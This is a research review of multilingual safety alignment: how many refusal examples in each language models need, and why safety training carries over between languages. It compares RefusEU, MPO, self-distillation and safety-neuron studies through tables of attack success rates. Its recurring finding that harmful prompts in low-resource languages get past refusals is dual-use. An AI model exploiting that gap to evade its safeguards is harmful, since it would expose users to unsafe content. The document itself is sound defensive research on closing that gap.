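
There doesn't seem to be a published minimum. In the most informative experiment so far, a large model learned most of its refusals from English examples alone but still gave unsafe answers in some low-resource languages. Adding about 2,900 examples in each of those languages fixed most of these failures. A few hundred might have worked just as well, as they often do for ordinary chat, but researchers have mostly compared languages with safety data to languages without it, and rarely compared different amounts.

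### Twelve languages and four mixtures

Krasnodębska and colleagues ran that experiment with RefusEU, their set of preference pairs in twelve European languages. They started with the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, from which another developer had already removed the refusals. Any refusals after training therefore likely came from the new data rather than from Meta's original post-training.

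A language model wrote the harmful prompts separately in each language, so the Polish prompts are not translations of the English ones. The prompts cover 14 categories of harm, such as fraud, weapons and self-harm. The team set aside 1,400 prompts per language for testing, 100 in each category, leaving 2,889 pairs per language for training. They trained both models with DPO on four mixtures of languages. Two guard models judged the answers, and GPT-4o mini settled their disagreements.

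The table shows average attack success rates, in percent, for the six high-resource and the six low-resource languages.

| Training data | Pairs | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusals removed) | 0 | 67.17 | 68.69 | 59.77 | 58.99 |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.17 | 9.06 | 1.76 | 3.29 |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 0.59 | 5.18 | 2.56 | 3.85 |
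| All except English | 31,779 | 1.17 | 2.86 | 1.36 | 2.89 |
| All twelve ("balanced") | 34,668 | 0.17 | 0.77 | 1.06 | 5.98 |
| Meta's original model | – | 1.61 | 4.42 | 2.02 | 18.49 |

Out of 1,400 test prompts in an average low-resource language, the 70B model trained without refusals answered about 962 unsafely. English pairs alone reduced this to about 127, pairs in six high-resource languages to about 73, and pairs in all twelve languages to about 11. English pairs therefore accounted for most of the reduction, but the model trained only on them still gave nearly twelve times as many unsafe answers as the model trained on pairs in all twelve languages.

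The English pairs also helped some languages much more than others, which the average doesn't show. After English-only training, the 70B model gave unsafe answers to 19.8% of the Slovenian prompts and 13.5% of the Slovak ones, but only 3.2% of the Czech and 2.1% of the Polish ones. With all twelve languages in the training data, the rate was no higher than 1.5% in any of the six low-resource languages. A developer who only cared about Polish would have gained little from the extra data, which reduced unsafe answers from roughly 30 to 8, but the gain in Slovenian was large, from 277 to 21.

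Meta's original 70B model gave unsafe answers to 4.42% of the low-resource prompts. The model retrained on English pairs alone was less safe than the original in those languages, while the model retrained on all twelve languages was safer. This comparison favours the retrained models, because their training prompts and the test prompts came from the same process. The original 8B model's figures may not be comparable at all, because its rates in the twelve languages are all multiples of 0.05%, which fits a test of 2,000 prompts but not one of 1,400.

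The advantage of more languages also depends on the test. On two public benchmarks for toxic text, every mixture reduced the attack success rate from roughly 20% without refusals to below 5%. The mixtures differed only slightly, and 2,889 English pairs did about as well as twelve times as many pairs in twelve languages. This agrees with an earlier finding, which Aakanksha and colleagues cite, that DPO on English data alone also reduces toxic output in other languages.

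Even if 2,889 pairs per language are enough for this 70B model, they may be too few for a freshly pre-trained one, because relearning to refuse could take fewer examples than learning it for the first time.

### The smaller model did better on English alone

For the 8B model, however, the balanced mixture gave the highest attack success rate of the four mixtures when averaged over all twelve languages. The rate was 3.52% with the balanced mixture, 3.20% with data in the six high-resource languages, 2.52% with English only and 2.13% with everything except English. The balanced mixture gave the lowest rate only when the model was tested on the high-resource languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues write that it gave the lowest rates for both sizes of model, but this doesn't match their table for the 8B model.

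On average, the 8B model gave about 84 unsafe answers per low-resource language after balanced training and about 46 after English-only training. The team's general conclusion that English-only training is insufficient therefore depends on the 70B model's results.

The language of the small model's replies may partly explain this. After English-only training, the share of its answers in the language of the prompt fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian, presumably because it had started to refuse in English. If a model refuses most reliably in English, switching to English lowers its attack success rate. The 70B model almost always replied in the language of the prompt, whatever the training mixture, so it had to refuse Slovak prompts in Slovak, and the Slovak pairs made a clear difference for it.

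This can't be the whole explanation, because language consistency also fell after training on the balanced mixture, though less sharply than after English-only training. Still, Krasnodębska and colleagues suggest that forcing a small model to answer in the user's language can make it less safe.

The team also trained the 8B model on one language at a time. Each language had the same number of training pairs, so the runs differ only in the language of the data. The first column of figures below shows the average attack success rate over all twelve test languages. The second shows the rate in the training language alone, and the third shows the rate in that same language after training on English instead.

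| Training language | Average over 12 languages | Same language, own pairs | Same language, English pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.5% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| French | 3.5% | 1.1% | 4.3% |
| German | 5.8% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| Polish | 8.1% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| Spanish | 8.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Czech | 8.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Slovenian | 10.8% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| Italian | 10.8% | 4.7% | 2.9% |
| Slovak | 11.2% | 5.0% | 3.6% |
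| Portuguese | 11.5% | 4.9% | 0.4% |
| Lithuanian | 15.1% | 5.0% | 3.4% |
| Latvian | 20.8% | 8.1% | 6.2% |

English was the best single language to train on. In seven of the eleven other languages, English pairs made the model safer than pairs in that language did. Latvian pairs, for example, left more unsafe answers in Latvian than English pairs did, and they were far less effective in the other languages.

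The runs show that a pair in the user's own language isn't automatically worth more than a pair in English, but they don't rule out buying Latvian data. Many of the English-trained model's refusals were probably in English, and the team didn't run the same comparison on the 70B model. The quality of the pairs may also differ, since a Llama model wrote all the refusals and may well write better English than Latvian.

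### More languages or more data?

The balanced mixture has twelve times as many pairs as the English one. Because the prompts are not translations of each other, it also has roughly twelve times as many different harmful requests. The drop in the 70B model's rate in low-resource languages, from 9.06% to 0.77%, could therefore come from the additional languages, the additional pairs or the wider variety of requests.

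Going from English to the intermediate mixture of six high-resource languages multiplied the number of pairs by six and reduced the rate by 43%. Going from six languages to twelve only doubled the number of pairs but reduced the rate by 85%. Volume alone doesn't easily explain why the smaller proportional increase had the larger effect. The second step also added the languages in which the team measured the rate, so for the 70B model, it probably matters that the data includes those languages.

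The "no English" mixture is harder to interpret. It contains the same Polish pairs as the balanced mixture and lacks only the 2,889 English ones, yet the 70B model's attack success rate in Polish was 8.25% without English and 0.55% with it. English pairs might be that important for Polish, but results might also vary by several points between training runs, and the table gives a single figure for each mixture with no measure of spread. The gap between 5.18% and 2.86% is therefore weak evidence. The gap between 9.06% and 0.77% is more convincing because the balanced mixture did better than English-only training in all six low-resource languages.

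Two more training runs would help separate the effect of adding languages from the effect of adding data. One would use 34,668 English pairs, and the other would spread 2,889 pairs over the twelve languages, or about 240 in each. The second would apply the approach of the experiments on ordinary instructions to safety data. In those experiments, as few as 40 non-English examples made a clear difference.

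### The share of safety data in a mixture

Developers also have to decide how much of the whole training mix to devote to safety. Aakanksha and colleagues varied this share while keeping the languages the same. Native speakers had written their 7,419 harmful prompts in English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic, Russian, Serbian and Filipino. The training experiments used the first six, the only ones that their model, an early version of Aya 23 8B, supported.

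The team trained on only a small part of these human-written prompts, 100 per language, split evenly between global and local harms. They had a language model rephrase the prompts, which produced 5,457 preference pairs, or about 900 per language. They then combined these with translated general-purpose pairs in three different proportions.

| Share of safety data | Safety pairs | General-purpose pairs |
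|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 60,000 |
| 15% | 5,457 | 30,000 |
| 100% | 5,457 | 0 |

The 15% and 100% mixtures contain the same number of safety pairs, so comparing them shows the effect of diluting the safety data with ordinary tasks, not the effect of adding more safety data.

With the 15% mixture, SFT reduced harmful answers by 56.6% on a translated test set, and SFT followed by DPO reduced them by 54.7%. Neither model became less helpful. On ordinary prompts, a judge preferred their answers to the original model's 67% and 71% of the time, respectively. A modest share of safety data therefore didn't prevent the assistant from improving, at least when the rest of the mixture was better than the model's earlier training data.

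The training method made a big difference with the same data. GPT-4 judged 30.8% of the original model's answers to a sample of the human-written prompts harmful. The figure fell to 11.2% after SFT and 14.4% after SFT followed by DPO, but only to 22.3% after DPO alone. A developer who saw only the result for DPO alone might have concluded that the model needed more data.

Native speakers judged the same sample more strictly. They considered 56.7% of the original model's answers harmful, 25.6% after SFT and 30.5% after SFT and DPO. By their standard, training on 900 pairs per language roughly halved the rate of harmful answers. The much lower rates in RefusEU don't show that 900 pairs are too few and 2,889 are enough, because the two studies also used different models, test prompts and judges, and counted different kinds of answer as preferred.

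The same amount of data also helped some languages more than others. After SFT and DPO, harmful answers to the human-written prompts fell by 79.0% in Arabic and 72.4% in Hindi, but by only 32.1% in French. Aakanksha and colleagues suspect that training helps most in languages that were rare in the model's original training data. If so, a developer can't decide how much data a language needs from its resource level alone, because French, the high-resource language, improved least.

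### Global and local harms

The team then trained models on only one kind of harm, global or local, to see whether safety carries over to the other. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers with the 15% mixture. The original model gave harmful answers to about 26% of local prompts and 36% of global ones.

| Safety data | SFT, local prompts | SFT, global prompts | SFT and DPO, local prompts | SFT and DPO, global prompts |
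|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global harms only | 11.4 | 12.7 | 10.7 | 12.2 |
| Local harms only | 10.9 | 11.0 | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| Both | 10.5 | 12.6 | 10.6 | 12.9 |

Safety training carried over in both directions between global and local harms. A model trained only on global harms still gave far fewer harmful answers to local prompts. Surprisingly, training on local prompts worked better even for global harms. With DPO, it reduced the rate of harmful answers to global prompts to 8.0%, compared with 12.2% for training on global harms.

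Training on local prompts alone even worked better than training on local and global prompts together, although the combined set was presumably about twice as large, since it drew on equal numbers of each. Aakanksha and colleagues don't claim to know why. Perhaps the local prompts forced the model to learn what makes a request harmful because they contained fewer familiar English phrases, but no experiment has tested this.

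This result calls for some caution because the differences are much smaller without DPO. The GPT-4 judge may also miss some local harms, as the team points out, which would make every model look safer on local prompts than it is. In French, harmful answers to local prompts became more common after training, although the total number of harmful answers fell. The result is still a good argument for including some localized data, even when a developer can't afford much of it.

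### What researchers believed in 2024

Two influential papers from 2024 gave more pessimistic answers. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues argued that extra tuning does little for low-resource languages. They translated HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences, and trained Llama 2 7B on equal amounts of it in each of ten languages, five high-resource (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five low-resource (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Urdu and Mongolian).

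SFT reduced the rate of harmful answers from 77.4% to 57.4% in the high-resource languages, but only from 80.4% to 70.6% in the low-resource ones. (The paper gives the first reduction as 23 percentage points, but these figures give 20.) RLHF reduced the rates less, to 66.0% and 78.0% respectively. This was probably because of its reward model, which picked the better of two answers only 49.4% of the time in the low-resource languages, no better than guessing. Training on a single low-resource language didn't help, even in that language.

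These rates exclude irrelevant answers. In the low-resource languages, only 24.8% of Llama 2's answers were relevant before training and 28.2% after SFT. Multiplying these shares by the harmful rates gives the share of all prompts that got a harmful answer, which was about 20% both before and after training. The model refused slightly more often after training, but it also gave relevant answers slightly more often, and the two effects cancelled out. Most later studies define attack success rate as this share of all prompts, and by that measure the safety tuning had little or no effect in these languages.

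Shen and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck was pre-training, because Llama 2 had been trained on so little text in the low-resource languages. As evidence, they repeated the SFT on a version of Llama 2 with additional multilingual pre-training. The harmful rate fell from 70.6% to 68.2% in the low-resource languages and from 57.4% to 55.0% in the high-resource ones. Both rates fell by 2.4 points, so the gap between the groups stayed at 13.2 points. This test barely supports their explanation, although the explanation is plausible, since a model can't refuse a request that it doesn't understand.

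*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports that safety knowledge in English "does not readily transfer" to other languages and calls it essential to collect good safety data for each one. It adds that some languages benefit from transfer while others need more data of their own. The paper doesn't name these languages or say how many examples Meta used for any of them, and its safety benchmarks are internal, so nobody outside Meta can check the claim.

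Meta's researchers also found that their 8B models needed a larger share of safety data in the SFT mix than their 70B models to reach a similar level of safety. In RefusEU, by contrast, the 8B model was safer than the 70B one in low-resource languages after English-only training. This difference may arise because RefusEU contains no harmless requests, so a small model could do well on it by refusing too much, whereas Meta was trying to keep both unsafe answers and false refusals low.

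Later work contradicts the earlier pessimism about low-resource languages, though perhaps only for some of them. In RefusEU, every mixture cut the 8B model's attack success rate in low-resource languages from 59% to 6% or less. Neuwinger and colleagues trained several 7B and 8B models on safety data in 44 languages and found that gains in languages outside the training data were close to gains in the trained ones. Post-training can therefore help much more than it did for Llama 2.

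But the low-resource languages in RefusEU are Latvian and Slovak, while those in the work of Shen and colleagues are Igbo and Kamba. Latvian has far more digital text than Kamba, and Llama 3.1 is a stronger model than Llama 2. The older result could still hold for a language the model handles poorly. Before buying thousands of refusals in such a language, a developer should check how often the model's ordinary answers in that language make sense.

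### Does quality matter more than quantity?

Most researchers who have looked at this think the quality of safety data matters more than the quantity, but the evidence for non-English data is thin. Meta's researchers write that in extensive experiments, quality was "more critical than the quantity" of safety data, but they did not publish the results. They found errors and inconsistencies in the human-written data, especially where the safety policy was subtle, and built AI tools to help check it.

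Aakanksha and colleagues ran the clearest direct test of how answer quality affects safety. They ran SFT once on the answers that GPT-4 had picked as better and once on answers chosen at random from each pair. With the same number of examples, the better answers improved safety by 7.4% in the mixture with 15% safety data and by 12.2% in the safety-only mixture.

Lemofouet and colleagues describe three further results in their review of work on low-resource languages:

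- Paul and colleagues (2025) translated preference data into Hindi and filtered out the poor translations. Training on 40,000 filtered examples worked as well as training on 200,000 unfiltered ones, or better. The data included code, formulas and web links, so this seems to be a result about general preference tuning more than about refusals.
- Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a multilingual guard model called ConsistentGuard on only 1,000 examples, and it outperformed larger classifiers. It learned to write out its reasoning before giving a label, so each example contained more information than a simple "safe" or "unsafe". But a guard model only has to recognise a harmful request. An assistant also has to write a suitable answer to it.
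- In another experiment, researchers taught open multilingual models to refuse by training them on answers from OpenAI's o1-mini. Without filtering, this raised the success rate of jailbreaks by up to 16.6 points, because some of o1-mini's refusals were ambiguous. Filtering these out reduced the damage.

The last result matters most for someone deciding how much data to buy, because it shows that additional safety data can make a model less safe. A developer who adds thousands of machine-made refusals in a language nobody on the team reads might not notice that some are weak. If the Hindi result holds for refusals, five times as much data can also cost more than it is worth.

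Still, these results don't show that a small amount of good data is enough in every language. The comparisons are between good and bad data, or between a large unfiltered set and a smaller filtered one that still has forty thousand examples, more than the whole RefusEU training set.

### Is there a scaling rule?

No study found so far offers a scaling rule for non-English safety data. Such a rule would predict, for example, how far the attack success rate in Slovenian would fall if a developer doubled the number of Slovenian pairs. The main experiments couldn't have produced one because they didn't vary the number of pairs in a given language.

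| Experiment | Languages with safety data | Safety examples per language | Share of safety data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 1 or 10 | One amount, equal for all languages | 100% |
| Aakanksha and colleagues | 6 | About 900, or none | 0%, 15% or 100% |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Not specified | Not published | Varied, but not published |
| Krasnodębska and colleagues | 1, 6, 11 or 12 | 2,889, or none | 100% |

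RefusEU tests only two amounts of data for any one language, none and 2,889 pairs. When the training data included the six high-resource languages but not Slovenian, the 70B model gave unsafe answers to 11.1% of the Slovenian prompts. The rate was 1.5% with 2,889 pairs in Slovenian and in each of the other five low-resource languages. The first hundred Slovenian pairs might have brought nearly all of that improvement, or the rate might have fallen gradually as pairs were added. Two data points aren't enough to tell which, and the cost to a developer who pays native speakers per example would be very different in each case.

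*Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) directly tests how the amount of safety data affects two models, OLMoE and a Qwen model, that send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. The models were trained on different fractions of the available jailbreak examples. In most settings, 25–50% of the examples made them about as safe as the full set did, without a consistent rise in over-refusal. Results fluctuated more for stronger attacks, such as those that try to persuade the model. These findings suggest that safety training can plateau early, as chat tuning does. The paper does not compare languages, however, so the plateau may come at a different point in Slovenian than in English.

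Neuwinger and colleagues also saw diminishing returns when generating their data. As they added more paraphrases of each harmful template, or filled in more variants of it, the diversity and quality of the prompts improved less and less. They measured this in the dataset, not in the safety of a model trained on it, but it suggests that a developer who wants more data should look for new kinds of harmful request before rewording the old ones. A count of examples can be misleading for the same reason. The 900 pairs per language in the experiment by Aakanksha and colleagues all come from 100 human prompts, with about nine versions of each.

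The number of examples needed also depends on what the training method requires from each one, so it is different for DPO than for a method that needs only prompts. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a method that uses only the prompts from the XSafety test set, with no externally supplied answers. A developer using such a method still needs prompts in Bengali or Hindi but doesn't need anyone to write refusals in those languages.

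Without a scaling rule, developers have to find out how much data they need by trial and error. Meta's researchers did this for Llama 3 by adding harmful and borderline prompts in rounds and checking after each round how often the model gave unsafe answers and how often it refused harmless requests. A developer can start with English data, test every language the model supports, and spend the rest of the budget on the languages with the worst results. In RefusEU, that would have meant adding Slovenian and Slovak data long before Polish.

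## Why does safety carry over between languages, and can that reduce the data needed?

Safety training in English affects answers in another language when the model represents similar content in similar ways in both languages. Researchers have found this overlap for widely used languages, but in small open models it seems weak for languages such as Hausa and Twi. Several new training methods are designed to strengthen this overlap. Some need only a hundred translated preference pairs per language, or translated prompts without any written answers, but all still use some non-English data.

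### Neurons that several languages share

The most detailed explanation comes from research on toxic text. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained six models with DPO on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic continuation as the rejected answer and a non-toxic one as the chosen answer. They gave the models prompts that tend to bring out toxic text, in 17 languages, and collected 25 short continuations of each. The table shows the share of prompts for which an automatic classifier rated at least one of the 25 continuations as toxic.

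| Model | Before training | After English DPO |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya 23 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The larger models improved less, probably because the team updated under 2% of their parameters but all the parameters of the two smallest. After the training, all six models wrote less fluent text, by an automatic measure, and most of the larger ones wrote more repetitive text.

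To find out why English training worked in other languages, Li and colleagues looked inside mGPT. Each of its layers contains a block of neurons whose combined output is

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_j g(k_j \cdot x)\, v_j$$

where $x$ is the model's internal representation of the text so far. The vector $k_j$ is the pattern that neuron $j$ responds to, and $g$ turns the strength of the match into an activation. The neuron then adds the vector $v_j$, scaled by that activation, which makes certain next words more probable. Two languages can therefore share a neuron in two ways: text in both languages can match $k_j$, and $v_j$ can favour words in both.

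The team found both kinds of sharing. They trained a classifier on English comments to find the direction for toxicity in the model's representations, then picked the 100 neurons whose $v_j$ lay closest to it. Of the model's 196,608 neurons, these 100 included 36 that were active when it continued toxic English prompts. Some of the 36 make words about one subject, such as sex, more likely in many languages at once. When the team lowered the activations of all 36 by hand, the average toxicity score across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032. English DPO also lowered these activations in every language.

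This intervention is good evidence that the neurons help cause toxic text in all 17 languages, and it explains how English examples can change a model's Spanish or Russian output. But the overlap is stronger in some languages than in others. In mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, the languages with the least text in its pre-training data.

Li and colleagues also found a way to predict how well the training would carry over to each language. For 200 toxic prompts in each language, they measured how often a prompt's internal representation was closest to that of its English translation. Languages with more of these matches had larger drops in toxicity after English DPO. The correlation was 0.73, which accounts for about half of the variation between languages. A developer could run this check before buying any safety data, although nobody seems to have tested whether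 it also predicts refusals.

### Weak links in four African languages

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues examined refusals in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They translated harmful English prompts, then had native speakers correct the translations and write a localized version of each.

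The team did no training. They compared the internal states of finished models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For English, they took the average state for harmful prompts and subtracted the average for safe ones. The result, $r_{\text{en}}$, is the direction in which a harmful request moves the model's state, and earlier research connects it to refusal. They computed the same difference, $r_\ell$, for each African language $\ell$ and measured how much of the English direction it contains:

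$$R_\ell = 100 \times \frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_\ell}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}}$$

$R$ would be 100% if harmful Hausa prompts moved the state exactly as harmful English ones do, and 25% if they moved it a quarter as far along the English direction, however far they moved it in other directions. A negative value means they moved it the opposite way along the English direction. The table shows $R$ for the translated prompts in a middle layer.

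| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |

Only Swahili in Llama exceeds 10%. The localized prompts gave similar values (27.7% for Swahili in Llama), so local references are not the main reason the link is weak.

Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models often understand a request but fail to connect it to refusal. In one example, Mistral complied with a harmful request in coherent Swahili. But native speakers who read the outputs also found endless repetition, invented Bible verses, switches into unrelated languages and corrupted Amharic script, so in many cases the model may not have understood the prompt. The Amharic results are especially hard to interpret because the models split Amharic words into many small tokens, which could distort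 the measurements.

The link between $R$ and behaviour is also unclear. The team calculated that the models had, on average, about a 1% probability of beginning a standard refusal to translated prompts. Hausa had the highest probability, 3.6%, although the team describes its connection to the English direction as the weakest. Swahili had only 0.2%. These are averages over several models, so they may hide a better result for Swahili in Llama, but they give little support to the idea that a higher $R$ means more refusals.

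It is hard to say how unusual an $R$ of 5% is without the value for a language in which refusals are more reliable, such as German. The team argues that no open model of this size offers a suitable comparison language. German or Spanish might have worked in a Llama 3 model, since Meta reports collecting safety data in several languages.

### Is it the task, the languages or the method?

A model can write less toxic text by making certain words less probable, but to refuse a harmful request it has to recognise what the person wants and write a suitable reply. Li and colleagues note that earlier studies found little transfer for refusals. The difference between the tasks can't fully explain this, because in the RefusEU experiments English preference pairs alone prevented most unsafe answers to harmful requests in six low-resource European languages.

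The choice of languages explains more of the difference between the two studies. The toxicity classifier that Li and colleagues used only covers languages with a fair amount of digital text, and the four African languages have much less. Even among the 17 languages in the toxicity study, training carried over least to those with little pre-training text, so both studies' results could fit the same pattern. Language family is a poor substitute for measuring how well training carries over, because English-only training in RefusEU left over four times as many unsafe answers in Slovak as in closely related Czech.

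The two studies also tested different things. Li and colleagues trained models and measured the change, while Oppong and colleagues measured models as their developers had released them. Even if the link between English and Hausa is weak in a released model, more English training might still improve its Hausa answers. Testing this would require training a model on English refusals, giving it harmful requests in Hausa and Twi, and having native speakers check whether its answers make sense.

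### MPO: copying the English preference

If a model already refuses well in English, a developer can use its English behaviour as the goal for other languages. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, do this with a quantity they call the reward gap, which measures how strongly a model prefers a safe answer to an unsafe one:

$$\text{RG} = \frac{1}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid x)$$

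As in the DPO loss, $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the safe answer and $y_l$ the unsafe one. Dividing by the number of tokens, $|y|$, stops long answers from looking less probable just because they are long.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the average gap was 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili, and attack success rates on the same 100 prompts were 9% in English and 57% in Swahili. The gap is only a rough guide to safety. In Qwen 2.5, the gap was slightly larger in Swahili than in Bengali, but the attack success rate was also higher in Swahili (98% versus 69%).

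MPO trains the model to minimize

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[(\beta\,\text{RG}^{t} - \text{RG}^{d})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h^{d} - h^{d}_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2\big]$$

The first term compares the gap in a target language $t$, such as Swahili, with the gap in the dominant language $d$, usually English, for the same request and answers. $\text{RG}^{d}$ is computed with a frozen copy of the original model, so it stays fixed during training. $\beta$ is a scaling constant. The second term penalizes changes to how the model handles English by comparing the model's internal representation of the English prompt, $h^{d}$, with the frozen copy's, $h^{d}_{\text{ref}}$.

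Suppose $\beta = 1$, the English gap is 1.58 and the Swahili gap is 0.05. The first term is then $(0.05 - 1.58)^2 \approx 2.34$. If training widens the Swahili gap to 1.40, the term drops to about 0.03. If the gap grew beyond 1.58, training would narrow it again. By contrast, DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin widens, even for a badly translated pair.

Zhao and colleagues took 100 English preference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, and machine-translated them into six languages. They trained with MPO and several other methods, each on the same 700 pairs, including the English originals. The table shows attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B on MultiJail, the translated test set also used to test the 61 configurations.

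| Language | Original model | DPO | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.60% | 6.35% | 2.22% |
| Chinese | 20.32% | 3.17% | 0.95% |
| Arabic | 16.83% | 2.54% | 1.90% |
| Korean | 52.38% | 15.87% | 4.76% |
| Bengali | 49.52% | 22.86% | 12.38% |
| Swahili | 37.78% | 37.14% | 10.79% |

DPO helped in five languages but hardly at all in Swahili, even though a hundred of the pairs were in Swahili. MPO reduced the Swahili rate by more than two thirds, and it reduced the average over the six languages from the original model's 31.91% to 5.50%. (The paper prints 5.98%, which doesn't match its figures for the individual languages.) For Gemma 2 9B, which started out safer, MPO reduced the average from 10.95% to 6.77%.

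These attack success rates count irrelevant answers as well as unsafe ones, because only a meaningful refusal counts as safe. In a language that the model writes badly, some of the answers counted as successful attacks may therefore be nonsense, and a drop in the rate may be partly due to better writing.

MPO's results depend on how well the model behaves in the language it copies. When the model copied Arabic instead of English, the average was 16.99%. With Swahili or Bengali, it rose to 44.50% and 58.20%, worse than before training. For Qwen 2.5, which is strong in both Chinese and English, copying Chinese worked better than copying English.

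Zhao and colleagues also varied the number of pairs per language, which RefusEU did not. Adding pairs brought diminishing gains for every method, and with too many pairs some of the alternatives to MPO became less safe. This fits the early plateau seen in ordinary chat tuning. But every language in the safety tests was also in the training data, so the experiment doesn't show whether MPO helps a language that has no pairs.

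### Self-distillation: prompts without written answers

MPO still needs a safe and an unsafe answer to every prompt. The method in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* needs neither, because the model produces its own. A training step for a harmful Bengali prompt works as follows:

1. A copy of the model called the student receives only the Bengali prompt.
2. A frozen copy called the teacher receives the Bengali prompt, the same prompt in English, and an instruction to reason in English and then answer in Bengali.
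3. One of the two copies writes an answer.
4. At each token of that answer, the method compares the probabilities that the two copies give to every possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The teacher is more likely to refuse because it can draw on the model's English safety training. After enough training steps, the student should refuse the Bengali prompt without any English input.

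Some tokens matter more than others because the first words of a refusal largely determine what follows. The method therefore gives more weight to a token when the teacher's prediction is confident and the student assigns the teacher's choice a low probability. This weighting helps, but most of the benefit comes from the basic setup. With student-generated answers, Llama 3 8B's average attack success rate was 3.33% without the weighting and 2.03% with it.

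The researchers trained the models on prompts in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali and tested them in ten languages. The table shows MultiJail results for Llama 3 8B, again with invalid answers counted as failures.

| Language | Original model | DPO | MPO | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali (in training) | 13.97% | 1.59% | 22.22% | 2.22% |
| Javanese (not in training) | 39.37% | 6.67% | 22.22% | 5.08% |
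| Swahili (not in training) | 69.52% | 53.33% | 14.92% | 4.13% |
| Average of ten languages | 21.21% | 8.44% | 11.84% | 2.03% |

Safety training with standard DPO carried over well to Javanese but poorly to Swahili. On a second test set, it even raised the Swahili rate from 65.2% to 68.2%. Two other preference methods, ORPO and SimPO, made the Swahili results worse on both test sets.

MPO had a lower average than DPO in its own paper but a higher one here, and it made responses in Bengali less safe. The experiments used different versions of Llama, training prompts and sets of languages, any of which could have changed the ranking. MPO kept its advantage over DPO in Swahili.

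Self-distillation worked much less well for Qwen 3 8B in Swahili. The attack success rate fell from 94.92% to 63.81% when the teacher wrote the answers, while DPO left it unchanged. Unsafe answers made up only 6.67 points of that remainder, and invalid answers made up the other 57.14. The model reasoned safely in English but could not write a proper Swahili reply, so improving its Swahili would help more than training it on more refusals.

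The teacher's additional information mattered. The average for Llama 3 8B was 6.98% with only the English prompt, 8.00% with only the instruction, and 11.55% when the teacher got a ready-made refusal instead.

The researchers estimate that having GPT-4o generate the answers would cost $650 for ordinary fine-tuning and $1,200 for preference pairs, compared with nothing for self-distillation. These savings are too small to matter to a large developer, but they would be much greater if the developer would otherwise have paid native speakers to write the answers. Self-distillation also needs well-translated prompts and a model that already refuses reliably in English or another language it handles well.

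### Training only the shared parts

Other researchers try to find the parts of a model that handle refusals in several languages, and then train only those. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, look for neurons in the attention layers, which pass information between the tokens of a text. They use 802 harmful prompts with refusals and 1,000 ordinary prompts with normal answers in each language. They switch off each neuron and measure its importance by how much the model's output representation changes. For each language, they keep the neurons that rank in the top 3% for harmful prompts but not for ordinary ones. The shared safety neurons are those that appear in both the English set and another language's set.

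The team fine-tunes only the English safety neurons, about 0.5% of the model's parameters, on the English prompts and refusals together with their translations. Across English and six other languages, the MultiJail attack success rate fell from 31.47% to 2.22% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 10.93% to 1.59% for Gemma 2 9B, and from 19.86% to 8.75% for Qwen 3 8B.

To check that the neurons matter, Zhang and colleagues switched them off. Switching off each language's full set of safety neurons raised Llama's rate to 67.48%, compared with 34.28% for the same number of random neurons. Switching off only the shared ones raised the rate in the non-English languages from 35.08% to 40.74%, compared with 36.46% for random neurons. The first increase is 36 points and the second is less than six, although the paper calls the two effects comparable. Most of Llama's non-English safety therefore seems to depend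 on neurons outside the shared set.

Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, argue that single neurons give an incomplete picture, so they look for pathways that connect neurons from one layer to the next. They study neurons in the feed-forward blocks, which Li and colleagues also examined. Two neurons belong to a pathway if they tend to be active together more on harmful prompts than on ordinary ones, or if changing the first clearly alters the second. They then train only the parameters on the English pathways (0.46–0.71% of the model), using translated prompts and refusals.

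For Llama 3.1 8B, the average rate across English, Chinese, Korean, Bengali and Swahili fell from 34.92% to 4.58%, and the Swahili rate fell from 37.78% to 5.71%. For Gemma 2 9B, the average fell from 12.32% to 2.29%.

Both teams also trained other parts of the models on the same kind of data. These comparisons suggest how much of the improvement comes from choosing the right parameters. The table shows average MultiJail rates for Llama 3.1 8B.

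| Parameters that training updates | Neuron study | Pathway study |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 31.47% | 31.91% |
| The selected neurons or pathways | 2.22% | 4.97% |
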